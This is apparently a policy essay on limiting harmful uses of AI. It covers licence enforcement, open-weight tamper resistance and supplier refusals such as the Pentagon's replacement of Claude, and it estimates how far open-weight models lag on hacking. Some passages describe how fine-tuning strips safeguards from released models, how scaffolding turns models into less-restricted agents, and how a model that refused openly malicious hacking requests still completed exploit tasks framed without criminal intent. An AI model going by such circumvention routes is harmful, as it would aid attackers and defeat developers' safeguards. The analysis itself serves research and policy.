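At the end of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its terms, either for damages or for an order to stop a harmful use. That December, Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models, sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to generate images the service was supposed to block. Microsoft relied mainly on laws against hacking and other wrongdoing. This fits Henderson and Lemley's view that a company has a much stronger case against someone who bypasses a login than against a customer who breaks a usage policy.

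Developers also have a reason to avoid a test case. They train their models on websites whose terms often forbid it, so a developer that persuaded a judge to enforce such terms strictly would help the websites that want to sue it. Anthropic has already faced this problem, according to *License to Distill*, an analysis by Variant, an investment firm that wants distillation to remain legal. Reddit sued Anthropic for collecting posts in breach of its user agreement, and Anthropic argued that copyright law pre-empted Reddit's claims. In March 2026 a federal court rejected that argument, but only for the purpose of deciding which court should hear the case, and sent the case back to state court. The ruling concerns a website rather than a model and leaves the merits to the state court. Still, it suggests that a claim about how someone obtained access, rather than what they copied, can avoid pre-emption.

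In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of violating its terms by using thousands of fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). Variant thinks Anthropic would have a strong case over the false accounts but could rarely enforce a judgment in China. By April, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were instead sharing information to detect such copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Detection helps a company that hosts its model, but not the developer of an open-weight model.

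### Models that carry no limits

How courts treat use restrictions matters only for models that have them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Only 106, or 21.2 per cent, came with an acceptable use policy. Permissive licences covered 61.4 per cent, mostly the open-source licences Apache 2.0 and MIT, which let people use, change and share a model for any purpose.

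A developer can publish a list of forbidden uses beside a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, but the two conflict. The Apache licence grants broad rights and sets out all the conditions for passing the material on, and following the list is not one of them. A user accused of breaking the list can cite the licence in their defence. Chae and colleagues conclude that permissive licences leave little room for limits on use, and that Apache 2.0 leaves none.

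Alibaba's Qwen models, which make up 19.2 per cent of the sample, show how this happens. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but it releases the models under permissive licences and their download pages do not mention the policy. Chae and colleagues therefore did not count it. Counting it would raise the share of models with a policy to about 40 per cent, but Qwen users who have never seen the policy can hardly have agreed to it.

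More popular models did not have better safety documentation. Documentation varied by developer, and Meta and Google gave much more information than most others. This is encouraging because a few developers could change the figures considerably by adopting different licences. However, the figures count models rather than uses, and one heavily used model may matter more than a hundred others. Some restrictions are also unnecessary for harmless models, such as a ban on weapons use for a model that sorts customer reviews.

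Chae and colleagues want developers to use licences written for open-weight models, with a standard list of restrictions in the licence itself. This would end the conflict between policy and licence and give downloaders proper notice. It would not give the developer a copyright in the weights, and Chae and colleagues doubt that developers have one.

### Llama and the Chinese military

Meta has explicitly banned military use of Llama. In March 2023, it also tried to control unofficial copies of the first Llama model by sending copyright complaints to sites that hosted them. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta eventually gave up as the copies spread and recipients disputed the complaints.

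In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on an early version of Llama. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. In a paper published that June, they described fine-tuning the model to answer questions on military subjects and suggested that it could support intelligence work and operational decisions. They did not say in the paper whether the army had put ChatBIT into service. Meta responded that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and contrary to its policy.

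Meta could do little else. The researchers did not need an account that Meta could close, and a Chinese court was unlikely to order the army's own academy to stop. An American judgment would have had no practical effect on them, even if Meta had held an undisputed copyright and a signed contract. Better-drafted licences would therefore not have changed the outcome, whether or not Henderson and Lemley's doubts about American law are correct.

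A few days after the report, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama for national security work. The Chinese researchers had used the model without permission, but an American contractor with a legal department needs it. Meta's ban therefore probably had most effect on the American armed forces, even though Meta was less worried about them than about any others.

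The case is much weaker evidence about harm. The model had 13 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, and a research paper does not prove that any officer relied on the chatbot. The case shows only that a clear ban did not stop a foreign military institute from using the model and that the developer had no remedy.

### Safeguards inside the weights

A safeguard in the weights has a big advantage over a licence because it affects people who have never read the terms or do not care about them. A host's filters around the model offer no such protection after release, since anyone who runs the model can leave them out. Protection then depends on tamper resistance, which is how well a safeguard holds when someone can change the model's parameters.

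Current safeguards hold up poorly once others have the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. At best, a developer can make this slow and expensive. People have already produced thousands of open-weight text models with deliberately disabled safeguards, and modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The second International AI Safety Report found that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models than from hosted ones.

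Some researchers are trying to durably remove dangerous knowledge from finished models. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that the best such methods withstood only several hundred steps of hostile training. A step is one small adjustment of the weights, and training a large model takes many thousands of them. Casper was a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus and the first author of the survey, so the agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

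The expense of running and retraining the largest models may offer some protection. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that this work takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so mainly well-resourced groups can do it. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.ai, a developer that publishes such models itself. But Tse and colleagues also note that people can share a modified model once it exists. If removing a safeguard costs $100,000, for example, the expense stops most people only until someone pays it and puts the result online.

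### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing the relevant texts before training. A model that has only been trained to refuse questions about, say, growing a dangerous virus may still contain the answers. If the texts were removed, an attacker has to teach the model the subject as well as get around its refusals.

To test whether limits could survive later training, Kyle O'Brien and other researchers in 2025 filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's training data. According to Bengio and colleagues, the filtered model was more than ten times as resistant to acquiring the dangerous capabilities through later training as models with safeguards added afterwards. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training, but also discarded many harmless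 documents. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues dispute the result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026). In their own tests on the same models, they found that the advantage of filtering could disappear or even reverse.

Other results are mixed. One attempt to apply filtering to gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was ineffective. Casper and colleagues think filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It seems to do little about general tendencies, such as using abusive language, or about very narrow scientific topics. They regard its use against hacking as an open question, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

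Filtering training data suits only a small part of a typical acceptable use policy. Biological weapons require specialised knowledge that most customers never need, so a developer can remove it with only a modest loss of usefulness. Mass surveillance requires the ability to read and summarise records, which most customers are paying for, so no developer could filter it out and still have a useful product. Fake nudes fall in between. A developer can remove nude pictures from the training data, but pornography is easy to find, and the people behind the websites in *People v. Sol Ecom* used further training to add what they wanted.

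Bengio and colleagues say that it is still uncommon to test whether a model's safeguards hold up when someone deliberately retrains it to cause harm, and that researchers do not yet know how to estimate the worst case rigorously. A developer may therefore release a model after testing only the version it intended people to use.

### Autonomy added from outside

Limits on function can fail even if every safeguard in the weights stays intact. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It can act only when another program, called scaffolding, carries out what it has written, returns the result and prompts it for the next step. With scaffolding, a deployer can turn a model that answers questions into an agent that works for hours without human involvement.

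The benefits office is allowed to use a model to assess claims as long as an official makes each decision. A manager could change a setting in the office's own software so that the model's recommendation takes effect if the official has not objected within ten minutes. The model and the requests it receives would stay the same, but the software would now decide every case that the official does not reach in time.

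The office could get almost the same result without changing its software. If it gives each official 400 files in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each. Whether she really makes the decisions depends on her workload, her training and what happens to her when she disagrees with the model, and nobody can find that out by testing the model.

A deployer can also divide a forbidden function between several systems. In a military system, for instance, one model might describe the vehicles in a photograph while other software chooses a target among them and directs a weapon. The first model's supplier would receive only requests to describe vehicles. Bengio and colleagues add that AI agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same underlying models do as chatbots, so scaffolding can weaken a limit on use as well as a limit on function.

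Tse and colleagues similarly argue that changing the setting in which a model runs can alter the risk significantly even if its capabilities stay the same. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see that setting, and a host can see only part of it. A host can still restrict which tools the model uses or how long it runs unattended, and can notice requests that arrive at a steady pace all night. These measures at least make unsupervised operation harder.

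A developer that sells a narrow system keeps more control over its use than one that sells a general system with a rule against autonomy. Bengio and colleagues distinguish autonomy from generality, the range of tasks a system can do, and from intelligence, how well it does them. They regard systems that combine all three as the hardest to control. AlphaFold is extremely good at one task, predicting the shapes of proteins. If a deployer connects it to an autonomous program, the combined system still only predicts protein shapes and cannot pick targets or cut off anyone's benefits. However, a developer that sells only narrow systems gives up most of the market, because customers buy general models for their range.

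### Regulating modifiers or original developers

Governments could back up these limits with legal duties on the people who modify models, the original developers, or both. Williams and colleagues, who compare these options for the EU and Britain, count both fine-tuning and scaffolding as modifying a model. That makes sense because either can increase the risk. But fine-tuning an open-weight model produces new weights that an inspector could test, whereas scaffolding may exist only in a deployer's private software.

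Duties on people who modify a model would fall on those who raised the risk. A regulator could require modifiers to test the changed model for new dangerous capabilities and to report serious incidents. But modifiers range from hobbyists to large corporations, and they often know too little about the original model to test it properly. Williams and colleagues would therefore restrict any duties to modifiers who could raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

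Choosing those modifiers would be awkward. A rule that applied above a certain amount of computing power would cover a company that extensively retrained a model for hospitals, but it could miss a person who only removed the safeguards, which usually takes much less work. A rule based on the purpose or effect of the change would fit the danger better, but the regulator would have to examine each case.

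Original developers are fewer and richer than those who modify their models, so a regulator can supervise them more easily. It could require them to build in safeguards and to limit the changes customers may make through a hosted service. But original developers cannot foresee every modification, and if the law held them responsible for every one, they might forbid harmless ones too. Williams and colleagues also warn that a regulator with power over only the original developers might be unable to step in if those developers' precautions failed.

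For open-weight models, any duty on the developer has to take effect before release. Casper and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages, with limited access first, so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans while it still can. Tse and colleagues argue that open release calls for more cautious danger thresholds than hosting does, because a host can add protection later. Z.ai put its name to this argument even though a stricter threshold could delay its own releases.

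A third option is to keep the current rules, publish voluntary guidance, and clarify when someone who modifies a model must compensate people for harm under ordinary liability law. This would burden honest developers least and help small firms that weaken a safeguard by accident. But compensation comes after the harm, and victims have to find a defendant who can pay.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance and making any rules for original developers address modification risks. They would also prepare narrow duties for modifiers in case those measures prove insufficient. This order seems sensible for changes to the model itself, but less suited to the benefits office, where the harm came from a software setting and an official's caseload. Preventing that harm would require regulating the deployer, as the EU plans to do with its postponed duties for high-risk systems, but none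 of these rules would bind a foreign army.

### Evidence that would settle the question

A single appeal ruling would clarify the law on model licences more than further scholarship would. To get one, a developer would have to sue someone over a harmful use, preferably someone who had obtained the model second-hand and never accepted the terms. The operator of a nudification site would be a good defendant, because few judges would want to rule in the operator's favour. If the developer lost even that case, licences would be unlikely to work in less shocking ones.

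To test tamper resistance, several independent teams would need to attack the same protected models with fixed budgets of time and money, and publish how much of each every successful attack took. The tests should include models much larger than those in the disputed filtering experiment, which had 6.9 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of today's leading open-weight models. They should also cover harms other than biological ones. Evidence that a defence withstood attackers who knew about it and adapted to it would be far more convincing than another comparison between defences.

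Nobody seems to have measured how often people respect limits they could easily ignore. Researchers could take a random sample of modified Llama models and check how many still carry Meta's list of forbidden uses. They could then compare services built on Llama with those built on Qwen, counting how many in each group do something both developers forbid. A large difference would suggest that the licence influences behaviour, provided the researchers allowed for differences between the people who choose each model.

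The evidence about limits on function is inside the deployers' organisations. An inspector would need records of how long officials spent on each recommendation, how often they rejected one and whether they were right to do so. The inspector could also insert deliberately wrong recommendations and count how many the officials caught.

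## When one supplier refuses, does the harmful use stop or move elsewhere?

A supplier can refuse a customer altogether if it doubts that its limits on use will still hold after transfer. But the refusal can be pointless if the customer gets the same capability elsewhere. How often this substitution happens depends on how many suppliers there are, how differently they judge the use, and how long the customer would have to wait for an open-weight model that can do the job.

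### One willing supplier is enough

Suppose an interior ministry wants a model for a kind of surveillance that most developers find unacceptable, and each developer has a 5 per cent chance of agreeing to supply it. If ten developers decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, which leaves the ministry a 40 per cent chance of finding a supplier. With twenty developers, that chance rises to 64 per cent. In general, if each of n suppliers independently agrees with probability p, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

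A single supplier that accepts a harmful use can undo every other supplier's refusal. The talks on autonomous weapons have the opposite problem, because one objection can block an agreement that everyone else supports.

One supplier's refusal may not stop a harmful use even if every supplier means well. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, consider a group of agents who care only about the common good, any of whom can take a step that affects all the others. If each acts on its own judgement, the step will happen more often than it should, because the most optimistic agent decides for everyone. For example, suppose five laboratories could each publish a hacking tool that would do more harm than good. If each has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the tool beneficial, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one will publish it. Armstrong (2016), in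 *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may well have paid too much.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages agents from acting alone in such situations. If the five laboratories published only when at least three favoured it, the chance of releasing the harmful tool would fall to about 3 per cent. However, a majority can also block something useful, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who go ahead without wide consent. The curse applies to supplying a system rather than to refusing it, because a developer that refuses alone cannot impose its judgement on anyone as long as the customer can go elsewhere.

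The 40 and 64 per cent figures assume that developers decide independently, which they seldom do. They read the same research, hire one another's staff and often answer to the same courts. Suppose every developer refuses the same nine requests in ten because they are so objectionable, and each has an even chance of agreeing to the tenth. Each developer still accepts 5 per cent of all requests, but the customer now finds a supplier only about 10 per cent of the time, whether there are ten developers or twenty. Refusals are also more effective when few developers can do the work. If only three could, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of agreeing, the ministry would have a 14 per cent chance of finding a supplier.

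Money and political pressure make suppliers less likely to refuse. The formula holds p fixed, but a ministry that has been refused ten times can offer more money, and each refusal makes the contract more attractive to the remaining suppliers. A government can also threaten a supplier, as the Pentagon did. Developers could improve the odds of stopping the harmful use by agreeing to refuse together, although competition law may forbid rivals to do so.

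### The Pentagon's replacements for Claude

The American military found other suppliers almost at once when Anthropic insisted on its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons in February 2026. Three days before Amodei publicly refused, Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to let the Pentagon use its Grok model in classified systems, according to a 23 February report that Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites in a letter to Hegseth about the contracts.

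OpenAI's agreement came within hours of Anthropic's deadline, and OpenAI has since published some of the wording. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the department may use the models "for all lawful purposes", but may not use them to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy ...". That condition makes the limit much narrower than Anthropic's, because the Pentagon's directive does not require a person to approve each attack. OpenAI relies more on running the models only in the cloud. OpenAI says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. It also says the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when the parties signed it, so the department could not loosen the limits by rewriting its directive.

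The surveillance terms changed within days. On 2 March OpenAI announced an addition in which the department accepts that the contract prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. Anthropic had worried about purchased data because of a gap in American law. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

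The Decoder reported that users had rallied behind Anthropic, whose app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store, and that OpenAI published the contract details under this pressure. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have improved the terms on which a competitor replaced it. But the new wording covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance. Warren asked the department whether its AI contracts allow incidental surveillance, in which an agency collects Americans' data while looking for something else.

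On 1 May the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on the department's classified networks: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon Web Services, Reflection, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The choice of models was narrower than the list suggests, because Oracle is mainly a software and cloud company and, as Warren notes, Reflection had not yet released a model to the public. Warren complains that the department had given Congress almost no details of the contracts, and asks whether any of the eight received terms that it had denied to Anthropic. She cites a newspaper report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic into dropping its objections.

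Replacing Claude took much longer than signing the contracts. The department had allowed six months, but *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (Air Force Times, 2026) reported in March that some users were stalling and that recertifying the changed systems could take months. *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Claude was used in the war with Iran after President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using it. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Emil Michael, who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, said on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models, and that work on Maven, an intelligence system supplied by Palantir, had moved months earlier. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according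 to a BBC report carried in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The military had therefore kept using Claude for roughly seven months after Trump's order.

It is unclear whether the military ended up with worse tools. In March a contractor told Air Force Times that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. Neither man was a neutral judge, and the models had changed a lot between March and September. An official told Vincent that with Claude at home he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, but he blamed the difference on the department's platform, which did not let him build agents or connect the model to his email.

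So the military could replace a supplier, but doing so would take several months' work. It is unclear whether a harmful use moved with the contracts, because the Pentagon said it planned neither of the disputed uses, and outsiders cannot see what it does with its new models. The dispute has also made the department less vulnerable to another refusal, because it now has several companies it can turn to. Michael told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake, regardless of who was right in the dispute.

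### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's refusal concerned surveillance that was already under way. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank.

On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled" certain services, including some cloud storage and AI services, for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Smith said Microsoft did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, and that its review had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report. The company kept its other contracts with the ministry, including work on cybersecurity.

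The unit had probably moved the recordings before Microsoft cut off its access. The Guardian reported that the unit moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first article. Anonymous intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to put the data on Amazon Web Services. The destination is therefore less certain than the cut-off, which Microsoft itself announced.

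Seven weeks passed between the first article and Microsoft's announcement, and Unit 8200 needed only a few days to move its data. A supplier that cut off a customer on the day of such a report might disrupt the surveillance more, but it would be acting before it had checked the facts. The type of service also affects how quickly a customer can switch. Any large cloud company can store audio files, and a customer can copy them from one company to another. Claude was part of intelligence software that analysts had learned to use and officials had to recertify after the change, which helps explain why the Pentagon took months to switch and Unit 8200 took days.

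The software for transcribing and searching the calls may have been harder to move than the recordings. If the unit had to rebuild it, Microsoft's decision could have slowed the surveillance even though no recording was lost. Nobody outside the unit seems to know whether this happened. Microsoft had little information about it even while it was the supplier. Smith said the company's review relied on its own business records and, because of its privacy commitments, did not look at the customer's content.

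### How far open-weight models trail

If every hosted provider refuses a customer, the customer can wait until someone publishes a good enough open-weight model. This wait is the capability lag, the time between a capability appearing in the best hosted models and in open-weight ones.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute measured this lag for hacking with two kinds of test, described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* One consisted of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, at four levels of difficulty. A technically minded person with little hacking experience could do eighteen of them, while eight would usually need an expert with ten years' practice. Each model had five attempts at each task.

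The other test, "The Last Ones", simulated a company network of about 20 machines. Each model started with access to the network and had to complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs. This test is closer to a real attack because the model has to plan and keep going without help.

The best open-weight model at the time was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June. It did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and got as far on the network as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The newer estimate describes only the best open-weight model. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks,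 but on the network it did worse than a seven-month-old Claude model that had not been among the leaders in hacking.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI ran the open models on other companies' computers, so its actual costs may have differed.

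The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so success there does not prove that a model could break into a well-guarded company. AISI used fewer simulated networks than short tasks and regards the seven-month figure as the weaker evidence. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, which might otherwise have done slightly better. The results cover only hacking, and they do not predict how soon open models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made unusually large advances in April 2026.

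### Longer and shorter estimates

CAISI, the US government's AI testing office, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the best American models overall. The tests covered hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and CAISI combined the results using a method designed for school examinations. The method gives each model an ability a and each task a difficulty d, and sets the probability that the model solves the task at 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)), so a model has an even chance when the two are equal. CAISI picks the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving each of the five fields equal weight.

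On the resulting scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. With that gap, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task where DeepSeek's model had an even chance. DeepSeek's model had appeared only about two months behind on the company's own figures. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that were not public, and DeepSeek's model did noticeably worse on several tests that DeepSeek had not reported. A customer who is refused by one supplier and picks a replacement by its advertised scores may therefore get a less capable model than expected.

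In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model comparable to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, in overall ability and to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in hacking. CAISI did not calculate a lag from these comparisons, but the release dates imply about six months overall and four in hacking. The hacking result agrees with AISI's results on short tasks. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing a working attack and that stated no criminal purpose.

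Moonshot's Kimi K3 was stronger than GLM-5.2. Within the same limits on the simulated network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable hosted models did so in six and seven. The two institutes did not estimate Kimi K3's lag in months.

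An attacker can make up for an unreliable model by trying again. If Kimi K3's true success rate were one in ten per run, nine runs would have about a 61 per cent chance of producing at least one success, which is close to the hosted models' rate for a single run. That rate is uncertain because it rests on one success in ten runs, and on a real network each failed attempt would give defenders a chance to notice. Even so, first-attempt success rates understate the danger that open models pose to poorly monitored targets.

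Later measurements do not show a steadily shrinking gap. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026, compared with three months in an earlier Epoch figure. For hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind on Epoch's index.

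The most recent figures, for 3 December 2026, come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). It counted each open model's lag from the day a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and the lag grew daily because no better open model appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. A customer who refuses to use Chinese models, or cannot get them because of Chinese law, would therefore wait about three months longer.

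| Measurement | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag behind the best hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on the network |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months, judging by release dates |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
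| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring models from different years with a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. Once the leading models score nearly full marks on a test, for instance, a model that matches them may still be well behind on harder work. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Open models can therefore lag further behind the models a developer keeps in its laboratory, or gives only to vetted partners, than behind those it sells.

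In late 2026, a refused user will probably wait two to four months to get the general abilities of a new leading model elsewhere, and perhaps half a year to get its hacking abilities. Users can usually get anything that hosted models could already do in 2025 without waiting.

### What a delay is worth

A few months can matter a great deal if defenders use them. Suppose a new model can break into a certain kind of system, and defenders fix 15 per cent of the remaining weak systems each month. About 27 per cent would still be exposed after eight months, the midpoint of AISI's older range, and about 41 per cent after five and a half months, the midpoint of its newer range.

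| Months until attackers get the capability | Still exposed if defenders fix 15% of the remainder a month | Still exposed if they fix 5% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 27% | 66% |
| 5.5 | 41% | 75% |
| 3 | 61% | 86% |

If there are 10,000 weak systems and defenders repair them at the faster rate, the shorter lag leaves nearly 1,400 more exposed than the longer one when attackers catch up. If defenders work slowly, most systems are exposed with either lag, so the delay achieves much less. A refusal only postpones the attack unless a programme also gives defenders a new model before anyone else, so that they can find out which systems are weak.

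The calculation assumes that a fix, once made, protects the system permanently. This assumption does not hold for other kinds of harm. People cannot install a fix against a state that analyses their phone records, so a five-month delay spares them the analysis for five months but leaves them just as exposed afterwards. A court or legislature could extend that protection by acting during the delay, but legislatures rarely act that quickly. The delay is worth least for fake nudes, because open models capable of making them have been available since 2022.

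### Cost and visibility

Refusal does not automatically make harmful uses more expensive, though it is meant to do that as well as delay them. AISI's prices show that a criminal who loses access to Claude can switch to a model that costs less per attempt. But switching also brings weaker results, more failed attempts and the work of changing systems. A state that wants to run a large model on millions of people's records also has to find the chips. These obstacles probably deter a casual fraudster, who may lack the skill to set up a model, much more than a defence ministry.

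While a user's account is open, the provider can record requests, warn victims and pass evidence to the police. Once the provider closes the account, it can no longer see what the user does, and if the user moves to an open-weight model on a private computer, no other provider can either. This is a good reason to watch a suspicious account for a while before closing it, if the provider can block the most dangerous requests in the meantime. It does not justify continuing to supply a customer whose requests the provider cannot see. Anthropic, for example, could not see the Pentagon's requests even before it refused the Pentagon. OpenAI says that it runs its own filters on its models for the Pentagon and has security-cleared staff involved, so the change of supplier may have let outsiders see more of how the Pentagon uses AI.

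Refusal achieves nothing only if everyone who is refused finds an equally good substitute. In a hypothetical case, a provider bans 100 fraudsters. Forty give up, 40 move to a weaker model and do half as much damage with it, and 20 move to a competitor that is just as good. The ban reduces the damage by 60 per cent, even though most of the fraudsters carry on. If five gave up and 95 moved to the competitor, the reduction would be 5 per cent. Some fraudsters switch suppliers in both cases, so the dispute over refusal is about how many give up and how well the substitutes serve the rest.

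How much harmful use stops and how much moves elsewhere surely differs between users. A well-funded state that wants an ordinary capability will nearly always find another supplier, as both military cases suggest. A person with little skill who wants a capability that only two or three hosted models have may well be unable to get it until an open model has it too. A supplier can also refuse because it does not want to take part in the harm, and that reason holds even if the customer can go to another company. But a supplier that gives this reason should not also claim to have protected anyone.

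### Following refused users

Providers could work together to estimate how many banned users move to a competitor. Each could turn the payment details and other identifiers of banned accounts into codes, and an independent body could check how many of the same codes appeared at a competitor within, say, 90 days. The companies would not see one another's customer lists. This method would miss people who changed their identity or downloaded a model, so it would give a minimum for the share who moved and could not show that the rest had stopped.

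Investigators could detect some users who move elsewhere by tracking the harm instead of the account. Fraudsters often reuse web addresses, bank accounts and pieces of software. If a provider recorded these before closing an account, security companies could count how many attacks used them in the months before and after. The study would need a comparison group of similar fraudsters who had not been banned, because a fall in attacks that occurred in both groups would not be due to the ban. For minor violations, a provider could randomly assign users a warning or a ban and compare what followed, but it would be unethical to do this with anyone planning serious violence.

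The release of a strong open-weight model would also test whether harmful use moves elsewhere. If bans reduced fraud before the release but stopped reducing it soon afterwards, that would be good evidence that banned users had been waiting for a substitute. Police could add to this evidence by recording which models are on seized computers and when the owners installed them.

Suppliers have refused too few states to allow statistical analysis, and those states do not publish their records. For the Pentagon, an inspector general or a congressional committee could list the tasks Claude performed in February 2026, the model that now performs each one, and any task the department began only after the change of supplier.

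## Are states that deploy AI freely indifferent to its risks?

States that deploy AI systems others restrict may worry about different risks, or they may share the others' worry but fear that a rival will get ahead if they wait, though critics often say they are unconcerned with risk. A supplier's refusal rarely keeps a well-funded state from an ordinary capability, but an agreement might still limit how the state uses it. Whether an agreement is possible depends on why the state deploys these systems.

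### Three explanations and two games

A state may field drones that choose their own targets for different reasons. It may not care whom they kill, in which case it will field them whatever other states do and give them up only for something it wants more. It may rank risks differently, believing that drones make fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers, yet control chatbots tightly because it fears political unrest. How such a state treats one use of AI is then weak evidence of how it will treat another. Or it may fear falling behind, and field drones it thinks are dangerous because it expects its enemy to do the same.

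Fear of falling behind can produce two situations, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. In the tables below, the first number is an outcome's value to state A and the second is its value to state B. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A deploys** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

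If B holds back, A gets 4 by deploying and 3 by holding back. If B deploys, A gets 2 by deploying and 1 by holding back. A therefore deploys whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both deploy and get 2, though each would get 3 if both held back. A promise to hold back would not change this, because A gains most by breaking it while B keeps it. But if inspectors caught every state that deployed, and other states then imposed a penalty of 2, A would do better to hold back whatever B did.

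| Assurance game | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A deploys** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

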